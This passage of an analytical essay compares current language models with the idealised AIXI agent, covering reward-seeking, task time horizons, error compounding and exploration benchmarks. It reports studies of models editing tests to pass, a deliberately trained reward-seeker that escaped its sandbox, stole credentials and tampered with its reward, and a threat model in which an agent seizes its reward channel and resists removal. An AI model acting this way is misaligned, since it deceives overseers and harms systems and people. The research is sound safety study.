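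These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Turner's claim. A robot that had learned only about rubbish and bins wouldn't change its behaviour after reading what its trainer rewards, but for at least one model, on tasks like these, beliefs about reward had become one of the causes of behaviour. Evidence from inside another model supports this. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

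But the evidence of growth comes from a single run, on mostly short tasks. A reader of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* objected that safety training might have strengthened the leadership's side, and that it is odd for the leadership to have strong views on quotation marks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect, which may depend on how much and what kind of reinforcement learning a model has had. The null result is also hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked, and they warn that a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model could be due to the setup.

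The experiment also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a family of motivations that training could favour equally. AIXI would treat "the grader likes double quotes" as a hypothesis and drop it if double quotes kept earning nothing. The evaluations delivered no reward, and showing that a model acts on this belief doesn't show whether it would drop it as AIXI would.

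### Reward now and reward later

Models that learn to cheat in training become more sensitive to their grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

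Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied this at a larger scale at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus, on 80 production environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to obtain an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The checkpoint it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no misbehaviour that would earn reward.

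So it does pursue reward flexibly, over long sequences of actions and by methods its developers didn't intend. In this it resembles AIXI more than the agent that runs to the right. But Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it seeks reward beyond the current episode. Suppose an action lowers reward by 0.3 now and raises it by 0.1 in each of the next ten episodes. An agent that cares only about the current episode would refuse, but AIXI, with a horizon that covers all eleven, would accept for a net gain of 0.7. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* treats this narrow focus as typical and describes a reward-seeker as caring only about the reward for its current actions.

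The narrowness follows from how developers train models. The update formula above credits a run's tokens only with that run's score, so it never directly reinforces giving up reward in one episode to get more in a later one. AIXI would be a closer match if its planning horizon stopped at the end of each episode. Continual learning could change this if developers spread credit for one reward over many tasks.

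Some trained behaviour doesn't involve pursuing anything. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist describes getting Claude Opus to agree that a user dislikes one of its habits, and says it then continues the habit. A model trying to satisfy the user, or even a careless judge, would stop. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* calls such habits reflexes, and gives the example of a clickbait writing style that persists however often users complain. On Nostalgebraist's theory, reflexes carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use but goal-seeking doesn't. Hacker-Opus fits the claim about goal-seeking. Turner's argument may therefore hold for a model's prose style but not for its conduct in a coding test.

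An agent can also have a goal but not use its full ability to pursue it, which AIXI never does. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures how fully models use their abilities for a goal stated in the prompt. It tests each ability in separate subtasks, uses the results to predict how well the model should do on a larger task that needs all of them, and compares the prediction with the model's actual performance. In a simplified example, a model that succeeds on 90% of measuring subtasks and 90% of planning subtasks should complete 81% of tasks that need both, if errors are independent. If it completes only 54%, it is using two-thirds of its ability.

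Models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly fell short of full goal-directedness. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts urging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. The models were from early 2025, and later reinforcement learning may well have narrowed the gap. The measure helps in comparing models with AIXI because it separates weak effort from weak ability. But a high score would show only that a model works hard for whatever goal it is given. A perfectly obedient assistant and a perfect reward-seeker told to get a high score could both reach the maximum.

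### Reward as a message

The critic in the July 2026 discussion of AIXI Labs thought that AIXI solves a different problem from the one developers face, because reward plays a different role in each. Developers use reward to tell a system what they want, while in AIXI's problem reward is the thing to maximise, whether or not it conveys anything. The criticism was aimed at *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), a paper by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne.

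Cohen and colleagues imagine a box that correctly displays how good the state of the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: reward depends on the number the box displays, or it depends on the number the camera reads. The agent can find out which is true by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

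The earlier choice between left and right has the same structure. Suppose the agent can earn 0.6 per step by improving the world, gives probability $q$ to the camera hypothesis, and would earn 1 per step with the card if that hypothesis is true. If it is false, the trial wastes one step. Over $m$ steps, the trial is worthwhile when

$$qm+(1-q)\,0.6\,(m-1)>0.6\,m,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad m>1.5\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

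With $q=0.01$, a horizon of 149 steps is enough. If the card works, the agent's best plan is to keep it in place as securely as possible, which includes stopping people from removing it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably do this, with catastrophic results. They assume, among other things, that the agent can think of both hypotheses, has no strong bias against the camera hypothesis, can run the test without giving up much reward, and could beat people in a contest.

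To the critic, this shows that no schedule of rewards can tell such a learner what people want. That is unsurprising, since nobody designed it to treat rewards as a message. The critic thinks a useful system solves something closer to an assistance game. In such a game, a person and an assistant share one objective, but only the person knows what it is. If $\theta$ stands for what the person wants and $U_\theta$ for the value of the outcome by that standard, the assistant chooses the action that maximises

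$$\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h)\;\mathbb{E}\big[U_\theta\mid h,a,\theta\big]$$

where $h$ is the history. Suppose a developer wants either a small patch, with probability 0.7, or a complete rewrite. The right job is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. If the assistant writes the patch immediately, it expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it asks first, at a cost of 0.1, it expects 0.9. So it asks.

An assistant of this kind also has no reason to forge approval. If it writes "approved" into its own record, the entry is the same whatever the developer wanted, so conditioning on it by Bayes' rule leaves $P(\theta\mid h)$ unchanged. AIXI, however, gains whenever the forged message brings reward.

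Cohen and colleagues anticipated this move and argued that the ambiguity returns. An assistant learns about $\theta$ through sensors, so it may come to treat what they record about the person as what matters. The critic replied that people also perceive one another through eyes and ears, and still learn what others want. The critic also objected that the paper ranks hypotheses about what people want by a rough analogy with AIXI, which doesn't solve assistance games. The comparison with people is a fair reply to a claim that the confusion is inevitable. But avoiding the confusion then depends on the assistant's prior, and people may succeed because they start with a good one. Pretraining on human text might supply a similar prior, which is part of the critic's case for current methods. The other part is that developers reward short episodes, which are easier to judge, through a channel that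 is hard to tamper with.

The experiments only partly support that case. Hacker-Opus tampered with its reward when it could, so pretraining on human text doesn't give a language model a strong bias against the camera hypothesis. The late o3 checkpoint put the grader's verdict above the wishes of the people who had built the grader. Penalizing such behaviour may not fix it. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) warn in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. But Cohen and colleagues' argument requires an agent that plans far enough ahead to defend its control of the reward, and Hacker-Opus showed no sign of pursuing reward beyond the episode.

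The critic is right about the problem developers are trying to solve, but the training algorithm has access only to the score. A model that treats the score as evidence of what people want can score exactly as well as one that treats it as the goal, and developers can favour the first kind of model only where they notice the difference. The critic asked AIXI's defenders for a sequence of agents in which each is better at assistance than the last, until one suddenly ignores people's signals as AIXI does. Hacker-Opus doesn't meet that challenge, because its developers chose environments that rewarded cheating.

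## Holding a course over long tasks

"Horizon" has two meanings in the comparison with AIXI. AIXI's definition includes a planning horizon, which is how many steps of future reward the agent counts. A task time horizon is measured for a trained model, and is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

Finishing long tasks and planning far ahead are separate abilities. An agent that only looks at the next item on a good checklist can finish a month of work, while an agent that plans a thousand steps ahead may fail a five-minute task because it misreads a file. AIXI carries out its calculation perfectly at every step, so it fails at a feasible task only because it doesn't yet know the environment. A long task time horizon therefore shows that a model has come closer to the reliability AIXI has by definition, but it is only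 indirect evidence about planning.

### How METR measures task time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes the best-known estimates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of the 228 tasks lack usable human times and rely on an expert's figure instead. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. A METR research note (METR, 2026) gives the formula for the horizon $t_p$ at any success rate $p$:

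$$\Pr(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},\qquad t_p=h\left(\frac1p-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length in human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. If $h$ is 8 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is 2 hours and the 99% horizon is under 5 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons.

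The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can run. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### The figures for 2026

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 4 minutes, and o1, released in December 2024, had one of 40 minutes. It also gives METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The confidence interval for that estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence for setting an upper limit on its ability. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

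On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or 110 days. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 197 days for all the models it had measured and 131 days for those released since 2023. The interval around the 131-day estimate extends down to 107 days, so the 110-day rate is not clearly faster.

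The same proportional increase in task length can require different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI from the results of 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

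The horizons are much shorter when measured on companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from such data that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and concludes that projections from METR's chart are more than 30 times too high.

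Part of the contrast between hours and minutes comes from the choice of success rate. If we draw a curve like METR's through OpenAI's two October figures, placing each at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, it reaches 50% at about 2 hours 10 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes. The rest comes from differences in the tasks. METR's are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours. Somebody who knows the project might finish the same work much sooner. Naam's criticism is therefore a fair warning against reading the chart as a forecast for ordinary jobs, but the chart still records progress on METR's kind of task.

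### Slips and repairs

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one error ruins the task, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to $s$:

$$n=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Reliability per step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
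|---|---|---|
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

A model with 99.99% accuracy per step can work ten times as long as one with 99.9%, but a test of single steps would barely distinguish them. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of tasks that models can complete grows exponentially.

The assumption that one error ruins the task is false for an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes. Suppose it makes a slip with probability $\varepsilon$ per step and repairs a fraction $c$ of its slips. Only the others are fatal, so the number of steps at 50% success becomes about

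$$n\approx\frac{\ln 2}{\varepsilon\,(1-c)}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and no repair, this is 693 steps. If the agent repairs nine slips out of ten, it is 6,931 steps, the same as if the agent made a tenth as many slips and repaired none.

The agent can also slip while repairing an earlier slip. If it slips at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per step and each repair takes $r$ steps, the job takes $1/(1-\varepsilon r)$ times as long on average. With a slip every 100 steps and repairs of 20 steps, that is 25% longer. With repairs of 100 steps, the agent makes new slips as fast as it repairs old ones. Some slips, such as deleting the only copy of a database, can't be repaired.

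AIXI recovers from errors by construction, because it plans again from the actual history after every percept. If a faulty device replaced one of its actions with another, AIXI would choose the best continuation from the resulting situation. Language models seem to have become better at recovering too. METR's original paper compared a sample of failed runs by GPT-4 with failed runs by a later model, and found that the later model was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating the action that had failed.

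### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

Toby Ord proposed a simple account of METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a human would take. Each agent then has a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

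People did better than this model predicts. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, from which the model predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis:

$$\Pr(\text{success})=e^{-(t/s)^{k}}$$

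Here $s$ sets the scale and $k$ the shape. If $k=1$, the failure rate is constant, and if $k$ is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* puts $k$ at about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people. On a task eight times as long as the 50% horizon, a constant failure rate gives a 0.4% chance of success, $k=0.6$ gives 9%, and $k=0.37$ gives 22%, which fits the human figure. If models do become less likely to fail as they proceed, that would suggest they settle into a task and correct themselves.

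But a curve of this shape can arise without that improvement. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour, the other half have one of 16 hours, and the failure rate never changes within a task. Average success is then 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 45% at four hours would give only 20% at eight. The decline is slower here only because the eight-hour tasks that agents still complete are mostly the easier ones, with the 16-hour half-life. OpenAI's figures, 46% and 35%, follow the same pattern, so we can't conclude from them that its agents become more reliable during a task.

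Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of METR's kind or Hamilton's, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Zhao also found a way to get further, by using repeated runs of the same task. Let a task with difficulty $Z$ have success probability $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$, where $k$ now describes what happens within the task. The probability that two independent runs both succeed is

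$$\big(e^{-Z(t/s)^k}\big)^2=e^{-2Z(t/s)^k}=e^{-Z(2^{1/k}t/s)^k}$$

This is the probability that one run succeeds on a task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. If the failure rate within tasks is constant, two successes at four hours are as likely as one success at eight hours. In the example with two kinds of task, both probabilities are 36%. If the rate rises within tasks, two successes at four hours are as likely as one success at some length below eight hours.

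In METR's data, there was no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in METR's older data set, the evidence pointed to a rising rate. In the newer data set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

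The method assumes that runs are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer. If the last assumption is false, the result may mean only that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time does. Zhao says that researchers can't tell the two readings apart from these data and would have to test the same task at several lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make production decisions, also reports that the failure rate accelerates. When the agents directed themselves, performance collapsed in as few as 16 steps. Hamilton's curves remain useful for interpolating success rates, but they are not evidence that models get better at staying on course as a task goes on.

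### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues varied the length of a single task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time when it answered without reasoning first.

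Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the model's context so that a chosen fraction were wrong. When none were wrong, the largest models were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the fraction of wrong answers rose, even in larger models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

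A Bayesian predictor of text would do the same. Suppose that 95% of the people who write such lists make errors 1% of the time, and the other 5% are careless and make errors 30% of the time. Before seeing any answers, the predictor expects an error with a probability of about 2.5%. After one error, the probability that the writer is careless rises to 61%, and the probability of another error rises to about 19%. This is correct if somebody else wrote the list. For an agent, it is another case of treating its own outputs as evidence, and a single error makes the agent more careless.

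Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may pay less attention to earlier turns because their context no longer contains the reasoning from them. Removing old turns from the context also helped models that don't reason, which supports the second explanation. If that explanation is right, paying less attention to earlier turns is also a drawback, because a longer project often depends on what happened in them.

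Reasoning also let models do longer sums in one go. At a success rate of 80%, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula above, GPT-5's figure corresponds to 99.99% reliability per addition. These are 2025 models on an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including web shopping.

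### Systematic and scattered failures

If AIXI fails, it fails systematically. Apart from ties, it takes the same action whenever it has the same history, and a false hypothesis leads it astray in a consistent direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks whether language models fail in this way or more haphazardly. It runs a model many times on the same question and splits the error into bias, which is the part that all runs share, and variance, the part that differs from run to run. Its measure of incoherence is the share due to variance:

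$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

On every task in the paper, this share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer. In several settings, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The paper concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, models are not becoming more like AIXI as their tasks get longer.

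The measure is a ratio, which weakens this conclusion. If we score success as 1 and failure as 0, and a model succeeds with probability $p$, the total error is $1-p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, which is $p$. A model that always fails scores 0, and one that fails once in a hundred runs scores 0.99. Incoherence can therefore rise because systematic errors have become rare, even if scattered errors have become rarer too.

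METR's repeated runs give a different impression. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, the incoherence is only about 1/6. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. So whether an agent can do a particular long task seems to depend mostly on the agent and the task rather than on chance. But pass/fail records don't show whether an agent that always fails makes the same mistake each time.

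Hacker-Opus, the reward-seeker that Anthropic trained on purpose, also counts against the accident picture, though it may be an exception.

### Memory

AIXI conditions every prediction on its whole history. A language model can read only what fits in its context window. If the window holds a million tokens, and each command with its output takes up 2,000, it is full after 500 commands. An agent on a longer task needs something to replace the missing history, and each substitute loses something different:

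- **Summaries** lose whatever didn't seem important at the time. Suppose a developer mentions early on that another team shares the test database. The agent is working on something else when its window fills up, and its summary leaves this out. Three hundred commands later, it wipes the database. An agent with the full history would still have had the warning.
- **Files** keep every word that the agent saves, but the agent has to know that it should look. If it has forgotten that anything about the database might matter, it won't search its notes for it.
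- **Weights** hold what the model learned in training, and in most deployed models they no longer change. Whatever the agent learns about a project disappears with the context. A person who has worked on a codebase for a month no longer needs to look up how it fits together, but the model has to read its notes again every time.

Continual learning would address the last of these by updating the weights as the agent works. But the updates don't store the history either, and it is hard to check what the model has retained. Because the same weights encode everything else the model knows, new learning can also damage old skills.

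Models do not use all the text in their context window equally well. In the running-totals experiment, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, even when their history contained no errors.

Replacing a model's full context with a summary is like replacing a worker with a stranger who has only the worker's notes. Some long tasks can be completed despite many such handovers. Others depend on hundreds of connected facts about one project, which no newcomer could absorb from notes in an hour. Sceptics expect language models to keep struggling with the second kind. METR's tasks can't show whether the sceptics are right, because METR designed them so that someone with little prior context could do them.

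### The forecast of a fixed horizon

In a 2025 online discussion about AI progress, one sceptic made a forecast about agents that can now be partly checked. The sceptic had expected reasoning models to learn a compact, general way of reasoning that would work for any length of time, but each model seemed to have a fixed reasoning horizon, and developers had to train a new model to extend it. The sceptic predicted that more training would likewise make agents' horizons only slightly longer, with each extension taking far more computation than the last, and that agents would never learn the general method. An opponent replied that training in many varied environments would produce skills that transfer to new long tasks.

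The sceptic was wrong about the pace. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. If GPT-6 Astra can do a 40-hour task, the horizon grew more than seventeenfold in little over a year. The two-week migration of a large codebase was also much more than "slightly longer".

It is harder to say whether models have learned a general method. Every model that METR has measured still succeeds less often on longer tasks, and the horizon has grown mainly through new models. But people also succeed less often on longer tasks, so the decline alone doesn't show that models lack a general method. Better evidence would be whether a model keeps its success rate as researchers extend the same task far beyond the lengths it met in training. It is also unclear how much computation the models need, since METR's horizons don't include it.

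Present models are weakest where mistakes are hard to see. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. METR's November update has a similar result. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

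One explanation for the gap between these results and the week-long software tasks is that agents can repair more of their errors in software. When code fails a test, the agent learns of the error even if it didn't suspect one, so it can repair a large fraction $c$ of its errors. A poor research idea produces no error message, so the agent has to rely on its own judgement. If it prefers its first attempt to something better, $c$ is close to zero, and every later step builds on the mistake.

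## Learning an unfamiliar environment while acting in it

An agent that repairs code knows what a passing test looks like, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment may not know what its actions do or what counts as success. AIXI is general because it learns both from its percepts, so it must choose some actions for the information they will provide.

### What an experiment is worth

Because AIXI explores only to increase its expected reward, one can calculate what an experiment is worth to it. Suppose an experiment returns a percept $e$ and changes nothing else. Let $V(a\mid e)$ be the total reward the agent expects from action $a$ once it has seen $e$. The experiment is then worth

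$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a V(a\mid e)\;-\;\max_a\sum_e P(e)\,V(a\mid e)$$

The agent chooses after seeing the result in the first term and without seeing it in the second. The difference is never negative, because the agent can ignore the result. The experiment is worth running if the difference exceeds what the agent gives up to run it.

For the repair agent, a perfect test raises the expected reward from 0.6 to 1, so it is worth 0.4. A test that names the right function 80% of the time is worth 0.2. At 60%, the test is worth nothing, because neither result gives the agent a reason to change its repair. A report of "A" supports the repair it would have made anyway, and a report of "B" leaves the two functions equally likely.

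The formula fails when an experiment can do lasting damage. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 per step by familiar means. An unfamiliar command would raise this to 1, but with probability $p$ it destroys something the agent depends on and ends all reward. Over $m$ steps, trying the command is worth $(1-p)m$ and not trying it is worth $0.9m$, so the agent tries it if $p$ is below 10%. In the earlier choice between left and right, a longer horizon made a harmless trial worthwhile. Here the horizon doesn't affect the choice, because the possible loss and the possible gain both grow in proportion to it. With $p=0.05$, AIXI accepts a 5% chance of losing all future reward, because trying the command maximizes expected reward under its beliefs.

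More intelligence doesn't remove this problem if the only conclusive test of the command is to run it. An agent that avoids every doubtful command would never discover the harmless ones, so it needs a safer source of information, such as a manual, a person it can ask, or a copy of the system. Pretraining supplies a lot of this information. A language model knows what a command to delete a database does without having run one. AIXI starts with no such knowledge, and a bad prior can even stop it from exploring. A good prior partly replaces exploration, which makes it hard to judge from an agent's successes how well it explores.

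### Slot machines and scores

The first tests of exploration in language models used bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's payoff. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 mostly explored poorly. Many runs settled on one option early and never returned to the best one. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when the prompt hinted at exploring, asked for reasoning and included a summary of each option's results.

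Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) examined this weakness in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. Small open models tended to take the action that had done best so far, even after their written reasoning had correctly identified a better one. A greedy agent can get stuck on a worse action permanently. Suppose two buttons give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and nothing otherwise, and the agent presses each once. In 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4), the better button gives nothing and the worse one gives the reward. The worse button's average then stays above zero however often it fails, so the agent never presses the better one again. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more.

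Models can also improve when their only feedback is a score. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, put a model's earlier answers into its context with a numerical score for each, and asked it to try again. The answers improved over successive attempts, though the model's weights did not change. The model received reward as part of its input, as AIXI does. But the tasks, such as arithmetic puzzles and creative writing, were familiar, so the scores may mainly have helped the model choose among skills it already had.

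### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a much harder test with 135 turn-based games. At each step, the player receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no rules, no stated goal and no reward for partial progress (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

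The human baseline comes from 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they played. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* sets the baseline for each level at the median player among those who completed it, which is a higher standard than the median of all participants. In the 25 games for which ARC Prize released records, participants won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

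The score for each level is the number of actions in this baseline divided by the number the model takes, squared, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A model that completed every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as people did would score 7.8%.

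Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% within months. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in early July, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% two weeks later, GPT-6 at 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November.

These models win without trying everything. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The number of actions is a suitable measure for comparing these models with AIXI, which also uses computation freely so that it needs less experience.

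Astra kept notes on objects, rules and plans in its own compact notation. When it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, one program found routes, others modelled combat and moving patrols, and another compared predictions with what happened. This is the closest any language model behaviour comes to AIXI's method, since the hypotheses are programs, percepts rule some of them out, and the agent plans with the rest. But Astra uses only the handful of programs it generates, so it can fail on a simple game if the right program isn't among them.

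Discovering a rule by acting is also a different skill from inferring it from examples. ARC-AGI-2, an older test, gives the player worked examples of each puzzle. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, and the smaller model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.55%.

Some of that gap is due to memory. The program around the model, often called a harness, determines what the model can still read from earlier moves. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the harness discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% when the harness kept it and condensed older context. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes, if any, that a model writes. The table compares standard scores, mostly from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, with the best scores that ARC Prize lists.

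| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The OpenAI and Google models scored highest with an adapter that preserves their reasoning between moves. AIXI conditions on its entire history, so these scores measure how well the models learn better than the standard scores do. The standard scores are a better guide to how the models would perform on a project too long to fit in the context window.

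A harness can also supply part of the method. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes a model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.33% to 95.35% without any change to its weights, though the team reran its low-scoring games with more reasoning and kept the better result. How far such gains carry over depends on the harness. The Decoder describes a hand-built harness that scored 97.1% on a game its builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

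ARC-AGI-3 barely tests how agents handle traps. ARC Prize did find at least one level where an early choice, made before the player could know better, ruled out the shortest solution. It loosened the baseline in response, which is fair to players but means that irreversible mistakes lower the score less.

### Choosing experiments

Scientific research has the same structure, except that experiments take a lot of time and resources. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments. Each model works on a fixed problem in AI research and decides what to try next. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments and reports the results. Work stops after 40 hours of computation on an H100, a widely used AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

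Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for eight tasks and used the best human attempt on each as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, at 2.3 times the efficiency of the baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computation to match what an expert achieved in 40 hours.

The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have not accelerated in the same way. The two trends are compatible if extra computation raises scores only slowly, because a modest improvement in score can then count as a large improvement in efficiency. For example, if an expert gains 5 points from each doubling of computation, a model that is 6 points ahead counts as $2^{6/5}$, or about 2.3, times as efficient.

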